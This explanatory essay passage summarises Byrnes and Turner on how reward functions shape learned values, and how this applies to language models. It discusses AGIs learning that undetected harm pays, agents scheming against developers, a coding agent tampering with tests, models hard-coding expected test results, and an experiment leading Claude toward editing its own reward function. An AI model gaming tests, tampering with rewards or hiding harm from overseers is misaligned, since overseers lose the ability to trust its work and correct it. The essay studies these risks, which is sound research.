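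He thinks human compassion also depends on selective updating. In his thought experiment, an omnipotent being offers him a series of increasingly bad deals. In one, he could press a button that would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens, far beyond any possible contact, and get his spouse a small bubble tea. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever find out. An AGI whose reward depended only on outwardly visible events would gradually learn from such offers that undetected harm brings reward.

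Byrnes proposes that the brain contains a learned detector of other people, which updates only when someone is physically present. The detector still works when nobody is there, so thinking of a distant victim can trigger negative reward. He considers this explanation simplified and partial.

Suppose an agent gains 1 from harming a friend and receives a penalty of 10. It has learned to value such harm at −10, and its step size is 0.1. If the penalty applies only when the friend is present, the value of secret harm rises above 0 after 23 undetected occasions. If the detector also supplies the penalty in the friend's absence, each occasion gives a reward of 1 − 10 = −9, and the value settles at −9. In this second case the agent's values match its reward exactly, and the friend is protected because the detector, which is part of the reward function, doesn't update in the friend's absence.

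The same arrangement can preserve a mistake. If the idea of a spider causes strong fear, the fear itself can make each encounter unpleasant, so it may last through thousands of encounters with harmless spiders until carefully designed exposure therapy changes it.

### What carries over to language models

Today's language models have no separate critic that judges their plans as they act, even if developers used one in training. For these models, the question is whether training moves the policy toward behaviour that earns more reward. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that the model-based design has an advantage because a clearly separate component determines the agent's goals. In a language model, researchers don't know where to look for the goals.

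Language models are also first trained on something other than reward. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes points out that this initial training on text turns observations directly into behaviour. A model that sees a certain letter come next in human writing learns to produce that letter in the same context. People imitate more selectively. Seeing an admired friend skateboard may make someone want to take it up, while seeing a person they despise do it may put them off. Byrnes therefore takes a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence that it isn't merely pretending, but he would not draw that conclusion about an agent trained from scratch on reward.

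This reassurance weakens as more of a model's abilities come from reinforcement learning. In 2025 Byrnes thought language models owed their abilities overwhelmingly to their initial training on text. He also saw small but increasing amounts of callous behaviour as developers used more reinforcement learning to improve performance. In *Reward Function Design*, he says his argument about agents that scheme against their developers applies equally to future language models if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

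Developers can limit how far reinforcement learning changes a model by penalizing departures from its original behaviour. If π₀ is the original policy, r the reward and β the strength of the usual penalty, the policy with the best total score satisfies

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \pi_0(a)\,e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

Suppose a language model faces the coding agent's choice, with rewards of 8 for solving the problem and 10 for tampering, and originally tampers once in 1,000 attempts. The best policy tampers in 0.7% of attempts at β = 1 and in 96% at β = 0.2. A strong penalty (high β) protects against mistakes in the reward function, but it would also preserve a bad habit that the original model already had.

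Byrnes treats this as separate from sculpting desires because the penalty acts on behaviour, and a person can have a desire without acting on it, such as wanting to visit Paris for years without going. He also expects a powerful AGI to need strategies unlike anything in its training, which such a penalty would rule out. He acknowledges that the line between behaviour and desires is fuzzy and controversial for language models.

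It is also hard to tell whether a language model values reward itself. Language models sometimes write the expected test results into a program instead of solving the problem, but Turner calls this specification gaming and says his essay was about agents that pursue the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, toward modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. A model's written reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because a model that writes about getting a higher reward may be using the word loosely, repeating what it has read about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

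Even so, Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that an agent would form its main values before it had a concept of reward. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If the model starts with some tendency to think about getting reward, reinforcement learning can strengthen that tendency from the first update.
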